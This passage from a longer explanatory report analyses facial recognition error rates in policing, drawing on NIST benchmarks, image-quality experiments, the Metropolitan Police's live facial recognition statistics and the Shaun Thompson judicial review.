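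At the median, East Asian women had a false positive rate about 40 times that of Eastern European women. Two of the 38 algorithms had rates of about 0.5 per cent or less for all eight groups. The other 36 each had a rate of about 2.5 per cent or more for at least one group. An algorithm with a low rate for one group could have a high rate for another. For example, one had a rate of about 0.25 per cent for East Asian women but 5 per cent for South Asian women.

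Part of the variation comes from the make-up of the database. NIST approximates the FPIR as proportional to the number of people on file from the same group as the person being searched for. The database has 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, so in the 200-fold example, a factor of 3.4 comes from the database and about 60 from the algorithm.

The same adjustment reverses the comparison between West African and East Asian women. The median rate for West African women was half that for East Asian women, but the database held only about a ninth as many of them. With equal numbers on file, the typical algorithm would probably have falsely matched West African women about four times as often. The approximation fails for algorithms that do more than compare the probe with each entry separately, so these adjusted figures are rougher than those in the table.

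Mislabelled photographs and relatives cannot explain a median of 8 per cent. Grother notes that some apparent false matches in NIST's mugshot test are correct matches, because one person is on file under two identities. Twins and siblings account for others. But in the test by region of birth, every algorithm searched the same photographs, and one algorithm returned a stranger for only about 0.06 per cent of East Asian women.

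The test does not account for age, and it uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. It leaves out countries with much recent immigration from other continents, such as the United States, the UK and France, so it provides no direct results for Black Americans or British Asians, even though US and UK police forces use many of these companies' products.

### What the scores support

Industry groups and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argue that the best algorithms show negligible differences between demographic groups and that agencies should buy those. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* adds that, among the remaining algorithms, those with higher overall accuracy tend to show smaller differences. It also approvingly quotes the remark that algorithms can have different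 error rates for different groups "but still be highly accurate".

The data support the core of this argument. NIST reported in 2019 that the most equitable one-to-many algorithms were also among the most accurate, and two of the 38 algorithms in the table come close to equal rates. Face recognition therefore does not have to make far more false matches for women of colour.

However, a high ranking doesn't guarantee small differences between groups' false positive rates. In early 2023 Idemia, NEC, CloudWalk, SenseTime and Paravision filled the top 12 places in NIST's one-to-many ranking. Eight of the 38 algorithms come from these companies, though they may not be the versions that ranked so highly. Only two of the 38 kept every group's rate at or below 0.5 per cent, so at least six of those eight did not. A buyer who wants small differences has to check the false positive table as well as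 the ranking.

The remark about being highly accurate is true but not very reassuring. Some people who saw NIST's 2019 results asked why false match rates as low as 1 in 10,000 mattered. NIST answered that in a one-to-many search, such rates increase with the size of the database. The 8 per cent in the table is a rate per search, and an officer would notice it.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and academic critics argue that NIST's images, database sizes and settings differ from those in police use. Canmetin and colleagues, whom NIST quotes, call the benchmark's images "overly ideal compared to real world conditions".

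NIST concedes that it does not have images with every kind of defect, but it denies that poor images are needed to produce high error rates. For misses, the critics have a strong point. Blur, bad lighting and an awkward angle make people harder to recognise, and an underexposed photograph can cause more misses for people with dark skin. For false positives the case is less clear. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, these errors come mainly from real resemblance between faces and occur even in pristine images. All the gaps in the table arose with high-quality probe images. Poor images may widen or narrow them, depending on the algorithm, and NIST says that nobody has fully characterised this effect. The critics are therefore right that the benchmark cannot predict error rates in police work, but its good images do not show that it understates the gaps between groups. (The next section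 looks at experiments that vary the images and the size of the database.)

NIST largely agrees with the critics about databases. It warns that its FPIR table is useful for comparing algorithms on the database it used but does not provide general insight into others. In one of its examples, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and an algorithm falsely matches two women 100 times as often as two men. The FPIR would be about 18 per cent for women and 0.8 per cent for men, even though women are the minority on file. NIST can measure how often an algorithm confuses members of each pair of groups, but to predict the number of false matches, a police force would also need to know the mix of people in its database and the mix of people it searches for, which NIST cannot supply.

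Grother and colleagues conclude that when investigators use no threshold, differences in the algorithm's false positive rate are immaterial and the human response is what matters. That is correct for the length of the candidate list, which is the same for every group. But the differences may still matter for the list's contents, because an algorithm that gives strangers from one group higher scores could make them look like stronger candidates to a reviewer who sees the scores.

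When a system has a threshold, its owner often uses the value the supplier recommends. The supplier will have calibrated that value on its own photographs, perhaps of a different population, so false positives may be more common than the owner expects. NIST advises owners to test the operational system and to set the threshold for whichever group has the highest FPIR. That would protect the worst-affected group but cause more misses for everyone.

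The industry's advice to buy the best algorithms also depends on agencies keeping their software up to date. Grother lists the use of legacy algorithms as a risk and illustrates it with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms from Idemia and Paravision dated 2024 and 2025 gave the pair a similarity score that fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would reach. A 2014 algorithm from Cogent gave it a score that nearly half of such pairs would reach, so it could not establish that the photographs showed the same person.

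A police force that runs an old version of an algorithm, as UK forces did with the national database's search tool, cannot rely on the supplier's latest score. A new product may also differ from the tested one, because developers submit prototypes that are not necessarily on sale. NIST lists results by algorithm and version, so a force can find the results for its own software only if it knows which version it runs and the supplier submitted that version for testing.

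## Experiments with larger databases and poorer images

Critics of NIST's benchmark object that its images and database sizes differ from those in police work. Researchers can test the effect of each by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Their results on image quality seem to conflict, since poorer probe images produced fewer false positives in one experiment and more in others.

### Why larger databases produce more false positives

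A non-mated search returns nobody only if every comparison scores below the threshold. Suppose the software has a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million. Each comparison then stays below the threshold with a probability of 1 − FMR, or 0.999999. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that all N of them stay below it is (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself N times. In every other case at least one stranger scores above the threshold, so:

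FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With an FMR of one in a million, the formula gives these results:

| Images in the database | FPIR | Average number of false matches per search |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 0.0005 |
| 180,000 | 16% | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 19,000,000 | nearly 100% | 19 |

The first row comes from a NIST example in which a casino has a watchlist of 500 known cheats. Its staff should expect about five false alerts a day from 10,000 visitors. The second row uses the size of the National Physical Laboratory's test database, and the last uses the size of the UK's Police National Database.

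A supplier could advertise an FMR of one in a million as "99.9999 per cent accuracy". But at the same threshold, a search of 19 million images would return a false match for almost everyone who is not in the database. An FPIR of 0.3 per cent, the level NIST uses in its ranking, would require an FMR of about one in 6 billion.

### Where the formula fails

The Police National Database allows a rough check of the formula. At a threshold of 0.8, its search tool returned a stranger in 2.7 per cent of the laboratory's non-mated searches, which implies an FMR of about 1 in 6.6 million. For 19 million images, the formula predicts an FPIR of about 94 per cent. Police appear to use a threshold of 0.8 or lower, but before they briefly raised it in 2024, only 56 per cent of their searches returned anyone. The formula therefore seems to overstate the real rate considerably. Poor police images may be part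 of the reason, but the formula's assumptions are also doubtful.

People of the same sex, age and ethnicity resemble each other more than other strangers do, so the number of similar people on file matters more than the total. The formula assumes instead that any two strangers are equally likely to match. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* extends it by giving each pair of groups its own false match rate and counting how many people from each group are in the database. The police tool makes few false matches for white men, who probably make up most of the real database but only a sixth of the test database. The average false match rate from the test therefore overstates the rate in the real database.

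False match rates can differ greatly between demographic groups. For one algorithm at a single threshold, NIST reports an FMR of about 1 in 16,000 between Polish men aged 20 to 35, and 1 in 72 between Nigerian women over 65. In a database of 1,000 people from the same group as the person in the probe image, the formula gives an FPIR of 6 per cent for the men and nearly 100 per cent for the women. That threshold was for one-to-one comparison, and a search system would normally use a stricter one. *The Watchlist Imbalance Effect in Biometric Face Identification* (Drozdowski, 2021) showed that even an algorithm with equal error rates in one-to-one comparison may have unequal rates in a search if some groups have more people on file.

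The formula also assumes that a search consists of N separate comparisons. According to NIST, a "significant minority" of algorithms work differently. Some adjust their scores so that the FPIR stays about the same regardless of database size. Others organise the templates into a network of similar faces and compare the probe with only some of them. Only tests of actual searches can measure the error rate of such algorithms.

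Finally, the formula assumes a fixed threshold, but an operator can raise it as the database grows. This loses some true matches, though perhaps not many if the images are good. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which a larger database raised the scores of the most similar strangers but left those of true matches largely unchanged. In tests with 1,000 to 64,000 people, the share of searches that ranked the right person first fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the database size. Each doubling therefore lowered that share by about the same number of percentage points, whereas at a fixed threshold each doubling would roughly double a low FPIR. This helps explain how the best algorithms can find people among 12 million others. A larger database is most dangerous when its owner leaves the threshold unchanged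 or uses none. It also supplies closer lookalikes, which witnesses and reviewers may find harder to reject.

### Synthetic faces made to resemble police images

In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) studied image quality with computer-generated faces, which let them degrade thousands of faces in controlled steps and turn the heads. They generated 50,000 faces, used a second program to label them by sex and race, and removed those of young children.

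The researchers then drew a database of 167 faces, aiming to match the demographic make-up of the US population, and 167 probe images. The database contained the right person for 83 of the probes and not for the other 84. They varied the contrast, brightness, motion blur, head angle and resolution of the probes, one at a time. For each probe, the open-source algorithm ArcFace returned every face that passed the threshold its developers recommended. The researchers repeated the procedure 256 times.

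Misses increased as the images got worse, especially with blur and low resolution. False positives were most common when images were close to their original quality and generally became rarer with degradation, probably because degradation lowers the scores of strangers as well as those of true matches, so fewer strangers pass the threshold. However, low contrast or excessive brightness could also produce many false positives. (The paper's discussion says at one point that both error rates increase with degradation, which contradicts the finding that false positives generally became rarer.) Cuellar and colleagues warn that investigators are least likely to question a match when the image looks ideal. A false match of this kind may also survive careful checking, because clear photographs of two similar-looking people do look alike.

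The highest false positive rates were about a twentieth of the highest miss rates, but this ratio depends on the database having only 167 faces. A miss rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the highest false positive rate was at most about 5 per cent. If 5 per cent of searches return a stranger, the formula predicts that about 95 per cent would do so in a database of 10,000 faces at the same threshold. The miss rate would stay the same, because it depends only on whether the right person's score passes the threshold. The paper's definition of the false positive rate could also mean a share of comparisons, in which case the rate per search would be even higher.

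The study plots its results by race and sex but does not list the rates. False positive rates tended to be higher for Black people, particularly Black women, and were often lowest for white men. These gaps narrowed as the images got worse. Miss rates were generally higher for Asian and Black women, and those gaps widened as the images got worse. The database held relatively few Black women, so the number of possible lookalikes on file cannot easily explain their high false positive rate.

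Cuellar and colleagues conclude that face recognition is more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, even with the worst images and for the worst-affected groups. They cite a false positive rate of 0.0001 per cent for face recognition and 0.1 per cent for fingerprint comparison. The face recognition figure comes from one-to-one comparison of good images. As in the example above, that one-in-a-million rate rises to 16 per cent in a search of 180,000 images, so the figure is weak support for a claim about police searches.

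Experiments with synthetic faces also have limits. The generator may produce less varied faces than a real population has, and real police images often have several defects at once.

### Blur, low resolution and sunglasses

Researchers at the University of Notre Dame and the Florida Institute of Technology have run similar experiments on photographs of real people. In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) used mugshot-quality photographs of 26,400 people. They used each person's latest photograph as the probe and put the older ones in the database.

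These searches had no threshold, and the person in the probe was almost always in the database. The researchers counted an error when someone else ranked first. They call the share of these errors an FPIR. The standard FPIR covers only searches for people who are not in the database, so "wrong top candidates" is a clearer name.

With the original photographs, ArcFace very rarely ranked a stranger first. It did so for more than 1 per cent of women at the strongest blur, and for more than 10 per cent when the researchers shrank the faces from 224 pixels across to 28. Two other algorithms showed the same pattern. Blur and low resolution lowered the scores of true matches but hardly changed those of strangers.

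A face 28 pixels across has only about nine or ten pixels between the eyes. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) quotes forensic guidance that face recognition typically works better with 64 to 128, and the photographs in the National Physical Laboratory's tests had about 200. But according to Luevano (2026), faces from surveillance cameras may be only 16 to 32 pixels across. The experiment may have overstated accuracy on such images, because the researchers had already located and aligned the faces, which software often fails to do when images are tiny.

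Bhatta and colleagues write that there is a point at which searching "breaks" and errors increase dramatically. An experiment with sunglasses helps explain why. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, used an app to add dark sunglasses to photographs of 575 white women and 575 white men. They also chose a level of blur and a low resolution (37 pixels across) that each reduced accuracy about as much as the sunglasses did. The table shows how many people had a wrong top candidate with the algorithm AdaFace:

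| Change to the probe image | Women (of 575) | Men (of 575) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Sunglasses | 3 (0.5%) | 0 |
| Blur | 1 (0.2%) | 0 |
| Low resolution | 0 | 0 |
| Sunglasses and blur | 26 (4.5%) | 9 (1.6%) |
| Sunglasses and low resolution | 19 (3.3%) | 5 (0.9%) |

The right person's score normally exceeds the best stranger's by some margin. Sunglasses and blur each reduced this margin by about 0.19 on average, and together they reduced it by about 0.37, close to the sum. An error occurs only when the margin falls below zero. Either defect alone left nearly everyone above zero, but together they pushed 4.5 per cent of the women and 1.6 per cent of the men below it. A test that varies one defect at a time can therefore make a system look safer than it is.

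The results also cast doubt on judging by eye how easily an image can be matched. In this test, a sharp photograph of someone in sunglasses was about as hard to match as a visibly blurred one.

The researchers recovered between 28 and 38 per cent of the lost margin by adding sunglasses to every photograph in the database. In a separate test, training an algorithm on more pictures of people in sunglasses cut the rate of wrong top candidates for women by 43 per cent with real pictures and 57 per cent with synthetic ones.

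### Why groups rank differently in searches

Bhatta and colleagues also compared four groups using the original photographs. Since errors were so rare, they measured how far the scores of true matches were from those of strangers, relative to the spread of the scores. A larger separation means that errors are less likely. These are the results for ArcFace:

| Group | FMR at a shared threshold (one-to-one) | Separation, one-to-one | Separation, one-to-many | One-to-many, equal numbers on file |
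|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | second lowest | 9.94 | 9.98 | 9.55 |
| White men | lowest | 9.21 | 8.50 | 8.43 |
| White women | second highest | 8.35 | 7.28 | 6.84 |
| Black women | highest | 8.40 | 6.93 | 6.82 |

Black men had a higher false match rate than white men in one-to-one comparison, but the best separation between the right person's scores and strangers' scores in searches. Both can be true because a false match at a fixed threshold depends only on the stranger's score, while the top rank depends on the difference between the stranger's score and the right person's. Black men scored higher than white men against strangers, but also against their own photographs.

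The ranking of Black and white women reversed between one-to-one and one-to-many matching. The difference between them nearly disappeared when the researchers put equal numbers of people and images for each group in the database, so it came mostly from the database's make-up. The gap between men and women persisted with equal numbers, and with blurred or low-resolution images it was much larger than the gap between Black and white people.

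The advantage for Black men does not protect them in non-mated searches, which always return a stranger if there is no threshold.

### Searches with and without a threshold

The experiments conflict less than they seem to, because Cuellar and colleagues tested searches with a fixed score threshold, while the Notre Dame experiments used searches without one. A poor probe image lowers the right person's score. With a threshold, that score may fall below it, and the system misses the person. Strangers' scores usually stay below the threshold too, so false positives are rare. Without a threshold, the system always returns a top candidate, so if the right person's score falls below a stranger's, it returns the stranger.

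Pangelinan and colleagues later compared several rules on the same photographs. They searched for 2,123 Black men in databases of 2,500 to about 12,900 people, with and without the men's own photographs on file. The poorest probe images were 14 pixels across, with about five pixels between the eyes.

| Rule for accepting the top candidate | Probe image | Accepted when the man was on file | Accepted when he was not |
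|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set for good images | good | 99–100% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Threshold set for good images | 14 pixels | 0.6–1.7% | about 0% |
| Threshold adjusted for poor images | 14 pixels | 63–72% | 28–38% |
| Ten algorithms agree | good | about 100% | 6–8% |
| Ten algorithms agree | 14 pixels | 28–46% | 2–3% |

With a threshold set for good images, the system found few correct matches for very poor ones, but it also made almost no false matches. Adjusting the threshold recovered many of the missed matches, but the system then accepted the wrong person in about a third of the searches for men who were not on file. Even when the man was on file, between 16 and 34 per cent of the accepted candidates were someone else. UK police faced a similar choice between missed and false matches in 2024.

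With the same database, the best threshold was 0.495 for good probe images and 0.322 for the worst, and no single threshold suited both. Larger databases require a higher threshold and poorer images a lower one, so there may be no good threshold for searching a database of millions of people with a blurred still.

Over the range tested, image quality mattered much more than database size. With the worst images and an adjusted threshold, the system wrongly accepted 28 per cent of men who were not in the database when it held 2,500 people, and 35 per cent when it held 12,500. But the Police National Database holds hundreds of times as many images as the largest database tested, so the experiment cannot show which factor matters more there.

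When the probe image is good, a reviewer can take low scores as a warning that the candidates may be wrong. King (2023), a co-author of the Notre Dame studies, searched for his own face in a database that did not include him. The ten candidates all scored between 0.33 and 0.37, far below the 0.7 that he says indicates a likely match. But true matches also score low when the probe is very poor, so low scores no longer help a reviewer tell them from strangers. King suggests that police may need to reject poor images in investigations of minor crimes to prevent wrongful arrests. This would also discard some correct leads, which is easier to justify for shoplifting than for murder.

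Other checks do not rely on the score. In *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, Bhatta and colleagues look at where the top-ranked person's other photographs on file rank. If that person is the right one, they usually rank near the top too, whereas a stranger may resemble the probe in only one picture, perhaps because of a similar expression or beard. This works only if the database holds several photographs of each person.

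The last two rows of the table show another method, which accepts a candidate only when ten separately trained algorithms all rank the same person first. With the worst images, it wrongly accepted a candidate for only 2 to 3 per cent of the men who were not on file, and when it accepted a candidate for a man who was on file, it named him correctly at least 97 per cent of the time. But it missed more than half of the men on file. False positives were more common with good images, at 6 to 8 per cent, perhaps because clear photographs let all ten algorithms find the same lookalike. Pangelinan and colleagues caution that the algorithms might agree on a lookalike more often in a much larger database.

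## Live facial recognition in London and elsewhere

Live facial recognition avoids some of the conditions that make false matches common. Its watchlist holds thousands of images instead of millions, the police choose where to put the cameras, and a strict threshold keeps most people who aren't on the list from setting off an alert. London's Metropolitan Police, the UK's most frequent user of the technology, has shown that false alerts can be rare in such deployments.

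### Ten false alerts in a year

Between September 2024 and September 2025 the Metropolitan Police scanned 3,147,436 faces. The system raised 2,077 alerts, of which ten were false, and officers made 962 arrests. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives the false alert rate as 0.0003 per cent, which is ten errors divided by the number of faces. The same ten errors are 0.5 per cent of the alerts, which is also a very good rate.

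Results in 2026 have been similar. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) logs every deployment from January to mid-October, and its rows add up to about 4.6 million faces, 2,900 alerts and 17 confirmed false alerts.

A trial by the British Transport Police, which polices the railways, had the same error rate per face, but its only alert was false. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that opposes the technology, reports in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that the force scanned over 330,000 faces at busy stations.

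| Deployment | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | 3,147,436 | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Metropolitan Police, January to mid-October 2026 | about 4.6 million | about 2,900 | 17 | 0.0004% | 0.6% |
| British Transport Police trial, 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

A single false alert among 330,000 scanned faces is weak evidence about the trial's false alert rate, which could plausibly be anything from 1 in 60,000 faces to 1 in several million. The absence of correct alerts is more informative. London's street cameras produced one correct alert for about every 1,500 faces, and at that rate the stations would have had more than 200. Either hardly anyone on the railway force's watchlist walked past, or the system missed them, and the number of alerts doesn't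 show which.

The London figures also depend on how the force classifies doubtful alerts. If officers lose someone in the crowd, they may never learn whether the match was right. The 2026 log has separate columns for unconfirmed true alerts and unconfirmed false alerts. It records about 50 of the first and none of the second, so the force counted every unconfirmed alert as true. Even if all 50 were wrong, the false share of alerts would still be low, at 2.3 per cent instead of 0.6.

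### How the false share fell

South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that false alerts fell from 87.5 per cent of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025. The force made only three deployments in 2020, and 87.5 per cent is exactly seven in eight, so that figure may be based on just eight alerts. The improvement is real, but its exact size is uncertain.

Better software is one reason. The force uses NEC's NeoFace. Older versions recognised about 72 per cent of the people on a watchlist of 2,000 to 4,000 images and falsely matched about 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. The National Physical Laboratory tested a newer version in 2022, with the same street video it later used to test Corsight's system. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports that the software recognised 89 per cent of the volunteers at its default threshold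 of 0.60. With a watchlist of 10,000 images, Mansfield expected it to falsely match about 1 in 6,000 people, about a sixth of the earlier rate despite the larger watchlist.

The force also uses a stricter threshold than the default, setting it at 0.64 in every deployment in the 2026 log. The laboratory measured the effect of the threshold with a watchlist of 178,000 images, about ten times as many as the force uses, to produce enough errors to study.

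| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR | People falsely matched | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 15 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 33 | 8 | 22 | 3 |

(At 0.60, more lenient settings for detecting faces raised TPIR to the 89 per cent above.)

These rates allow a rough estimate of the stricter threshold's effect in London. With a watchlist of 17,000 images and a threshold of 0.60, the test implies an FPIR of about 0.024 per cent, or about 750 false alerts over 3.1 million faces instead of ten. The lower threshold would also have produced about 160 more correct alerts, because the system would have recognised 85 per cent of the watchlisted people who passed instead of 79. The force therefore avoided perhaps four or five false alerts for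 each correct one it gave up. The estimate is loose because the false positives at 0.60 came from only six people, but the stricter threshold looks like a good choice.

The system made 2,067 correct alerts during the year. If it recognises 79 per cent of the people it should, it also missed about 550, some of whom were presumably wanted for serious offences. It is more likely to miss people in crowds, especially short people, because others can block the camera's view of them. On the most crowded day of the test, it recognised 77 per cent of volunteers shorter than 170 centimetres and 91 per cent of taller ones.

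The third reason for the fall is that correct alerts have become more common. A larger watchlist contains more people who might walk past. By early 2026 the force was using about 17,000 images, while every watchlist before the 2022 test had fewer than 10,000. More correct alerts reduce the false share even if the software makes as many mistakes as before. Part of the improvement since 2020 is therefore due to whom the police were looking for and where they put the cameras.

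### When a system counts as equitable

Mansfield concluded that NeoFace treats ethnic groups equitably at thresholds of 0.60 and above, because the differences in false positives were not statistically significant. The differences were significant at 0.56. Black volunteers accounted for 29 per cent of the test's searches but 22 of the 33 people falsely matched.

The result at 0.60 is less reassuring than it sounds. White volunteers accounted for 45 per cent of the searches, yet none of the six people falsely matched was white. If everyone had been at equal risk, the chance of that would have been 0.55 to the sixth power, or about 3 per cent. This comparison was chosen after seeing the results, so it is weak evidence by itself, but the same pattern is clearer at 0.58 and 0.56. The most likely explanation is that the algorithm has the same tendency at every threshold but makes too few errors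 at strict ones for it to show.

The National Physical Laboratory's 2026 test of Corsight's system leads to a similar conclusion. The laboratory judged the system equitable at a threshold of 55 on Corsight's own scale, a setting some police forces have used. At 50, with a watchlist of 180,000 images, the false positive identification rate was 2.7 per cent for Black women and zero for white people. At 40, the rates were 10.2 per cent for Black women and 0.3 per cent for white people.

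The laboratory then estimated false positive identification rates (FPIR) for smaller watchlists. At a threshold of 50 and with 18,000 images, it expected an FPIR of 0.27 per cent for Black women. That exceeds the limit of 1 in 1,000 in police guidance, so it judged the system not equitable. With 1,800 images it expected 0.027 per cent, and judged the same algorithm at the same threshold equitable. The smaller watchlist lowered the expected rate of false matches for everyone but left the ratio between the groups unchanged.

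This is a reasonable way to judge harm, because a large ratio between two tiny risks may affect very few people. But a system can be "equitable" in this sense even if the groups face different risks. A force can also make an equitable system inequitable without changing the software, by lowering its threshold or enlarging its watchlist.

### Eight of ten

Eight of London's ten false alerts in 2024–25 involved Black people. BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* quotes the force as saying that the sample was very small and that "any demographic imbalances observed are not statistically significant". A result is conventionally significant if chance would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. Applying that test requires knowing what share of false alerts Black people would receive if everyone were at equal risk.

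The natural starting point is their share of the faces scanned. If that share is *p*, the chance that at least eight of ten independent false alerts involve Black people is:

45*p*⁸(1 − *p*)² + 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰

| Black share of the faces scanned | Chance of eight or more out of ten |
|---|---|
| 13.5% (their share of London's residents in the 2021 census) | 0.0004% |
| 34% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 1.2% |
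| 50% | 5.5% |
| 60% | 17% |

Eight Black people among the ten errors is therefore unsurprising only if at least 49 per cent of the faces scanned belonged to Black people. A stricter test, which also checks for surprisingly few Black people among the errors, lowers that cut-off to 44 per cent.

The force deploys its cameras unevenly. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026), Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the force to stop using the technology, counted 231 deployments in 2025, 145 of them in wards where the white share of residents was below the London average. But South East Londoner reports that slightly under half of that year's deployments were in wards with an above-average Black population. Even around Deptford High Street, which the London Assembly cites as an example of a site with many Black residents, 34 per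 cent of residents are Black. People who walk down a street may not live nearby, so these figures don't settle what share of the scanned faces belonged to Black people, but it is hard to see how it could have been half.

The force may have had a different comparison in mind, such as the ethnic mix of its watchlists. A watchlist with many Black people will produce more false alerts for Black passers-by, even if the algorithm is equally good with every group. If Black people made up half of the watchlist, eight of ten might be weak evidence of bias in the software, but Black Londoners would still have borne most of the errors. Jake Hurtfurt of Big Brother Watch made this point to South East Londoner, saying that the bias lies partly in how police use the technology.

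A large difference can also fail to be statistically significant. If Black people made up half the faces scanned, their observed rate of false alerts was four times that of everyone else, and if they made up 30 per cent, it was nine times. Ten errors are too few to measure the ratio well, and the absolute risk was small on any of these assumptions, at most about 1 in 50,000 per pass for Black people.

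Greater Manchester Police made a stronger claim with even less evidence. Responding to a freedom of information request in 2026, the force reported one false alert in more than 641,533 faces, involving a White British person, and wrote that independent testing of the algorithm had shown "no bias". One false alert can't show that a system treats groups equally, and the laboratory's tests found equal results only at certain settings.

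Settling the question in London would require knowing the ethnic mix of the people scanned and of the watchlist at each deployment. Police immediately delete the biometric data of people who do not match, which protects their privacy but leaves no record of who they were. A small sample would be enough. For the 2022 test, staff estimated the crowd's size by counting people in one minute of every half-hour of video, and they could estimate its ethnic mix in a similar way.

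A larger sample of false alerts would also help. The 17 in the 2026 log bring the total to 27, but the log doesn't give the ethnicity of the people falsely matched. If 22 of the 27 were Black, about the same proportion as before, such a result would occur by chance less than 0.1 per cent of the time, even in a crowd that was half Black.

### Shaun Thompson

On 23 February 2024 Shaun Thompson was going home from a shift with Street Fathers, a group that helps young people affected by violence. Near London Bridge, a police camera matched him to an image of his brother, who was on the watchlist. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), officers stopped and questioned Thompson, who is Black, and asked him to prove his identity. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him.

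Thompson had shown police several identity documents, South East Londoner reports, and they held him for 30 minutes. Garbett writes that they let him go after he showed them a photo of his passport. Information Rights and Wrongs' *JR of Met's Live Facial Recognition Policy dismissed* quotes the judgment, which records that his brother was on bail on suspicion of inflicting grievous bodily harm on him, so the camera had led police to the alleged victim.

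No threshold reliably prevents this kind of error. In Mansfield's test, photographs of a pair of identical twins scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, which is above the London threshold and typical of two pictures of one person. A pair of fraternal twins scored no higher than strangers do, so the system may not confuse most brothers, but it clearly can confuse some. An officer would also find it difficult to correct such a false alert by eye, because the two faces look alike.

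Thompson told the court that the stop had left him distressed, angry and afraid of being wrongly identified again. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy on live facial recognition. They argued that it gave officers too much discretion over where, why and against whom to use the cameras, and so violated the rights to privacy, free expression and assembly under the European Convention on Human Rights.

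In April 2026 two judges dismissed the claim. The policy allows live facial recognition only at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and critical infrastructure, or when intelligence indicates that a wanted person is likely to be at a particular place. It also sets criteria for who may be on a watchlist, and requires authorisation by senior officers and an assessment of whether each deployment is proportionate. The judges held that the convention requires a policy to constrain discretion enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, but not to eliminate it. The claimants objected that police could designate a hotspot based on "operational experience", but the judges read this as the experience of the force as a whole, considered alongside crime data, rather than one officer's hunch.

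They contrasted the policy with the one in *Bridges*, an earlier case in which the Court of Appeal had criticised South Wales Police for lacking clear criteria for whom to put on watchlists and where to use the cameras. The Metropolitan Police had fixed both problems in its September 2024 policy.

That policy dates from more than six months after Thompson's stop, and the claim concerned only the new version, so the court did not decide whether officers treated him properly that evening. The claimants also did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or breached the police's statutory duty to consider equality. According to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*, the judges wrote that the risk of racial discrimination had been "no more than faintly asserted". Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition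 policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

The Metropolitan Police won the judicial review because the court found its rules on live facial recognition clear enough. The court stressed that it was not concerned with the merits of the technology, and it refused to admit expert reports on its effectiveness and geographical reach. In the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, however, the commissioner, Mark Rowley, presents the ruling as proof that the force had designed its system to be fair, accurate and accountable from the outset, which is more than the court decided. The evidence for the system's accuracy has to come from the tests and the logs, and it is fairly strong.

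### What an arrest count leaves out

The force emphasises that none of the ten false alerts led to an arrest. Officers did not stop four of the people at all, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. On the other side are the 962 arrests, more than a quarter of them for offences such as rape, strangulation and domestic abuse. Six short conversations are a small price for that, and anyone who opposes the system because of its false matches has to explain why these benefits do not outweigh them. (Objections to scanning millions of innocent people are a separate matter, and better accuracy does not answer them.)

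Counting only wrongful arrests would make Thompson's stop look harmless. Officers held him for half an hour and threatened him, but they did not arrest him. The count would also leave out the embarrassment of being stopped in public and the fear of being stopped again.

It also leaves out people whom the system identified correctly. Garbett counts 925 people whom police stopped in 2025 because of an alert but took no further action against, compared with 1,130 arrests. In the 2026 log, more than a third of alerts ended in "no action". These are not false positives. Many watchlists include people who are not wanted for arrest, such as sex offenders under court restrictions, and police may stop them to check that they are complying. In July 2025 officers in Lewisham found that one such man was breaking his restrictions by using a browser that hid his search history, and he went to prison. But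 a "true alert" means the camera recognised the right person, whether or not the stop was necessary.

Averages can also hide the harm to people who set off false alerts repeatedly. In the Corsight test at a threshold of 55, three of 401 volunteers accounted for all seven false alerts. The group averages imply that five of the seven came from one Black woman, who set off an alert on about half of her ten walks past the cameras. The test's watchlist was ten times larger than London's, so her risk in London would be lower unless her lookalike were on the watchlist there. Mansfield notes that biometric systems commonly have a few people who are unusually prone to false matches, and that he could not find out why one of his own volunteers was among them.

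Thompson's fear of being stopped again was therefore reasonable. The average risk of a false alert in London is about 1 in 300,000 per pass, but that average does not apply to him while his brother's image is on a watchlist. He may also have no record of a previous stop to show police. Garbett asked the Mayor of London whether people stopped because of the cameras could get a record of it, if only to explain why they were late for work. The Mayor replied that police are not required to make a record when they stop and speak to someone.

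## Rite Aid's shops and the face scans of US immigration agents

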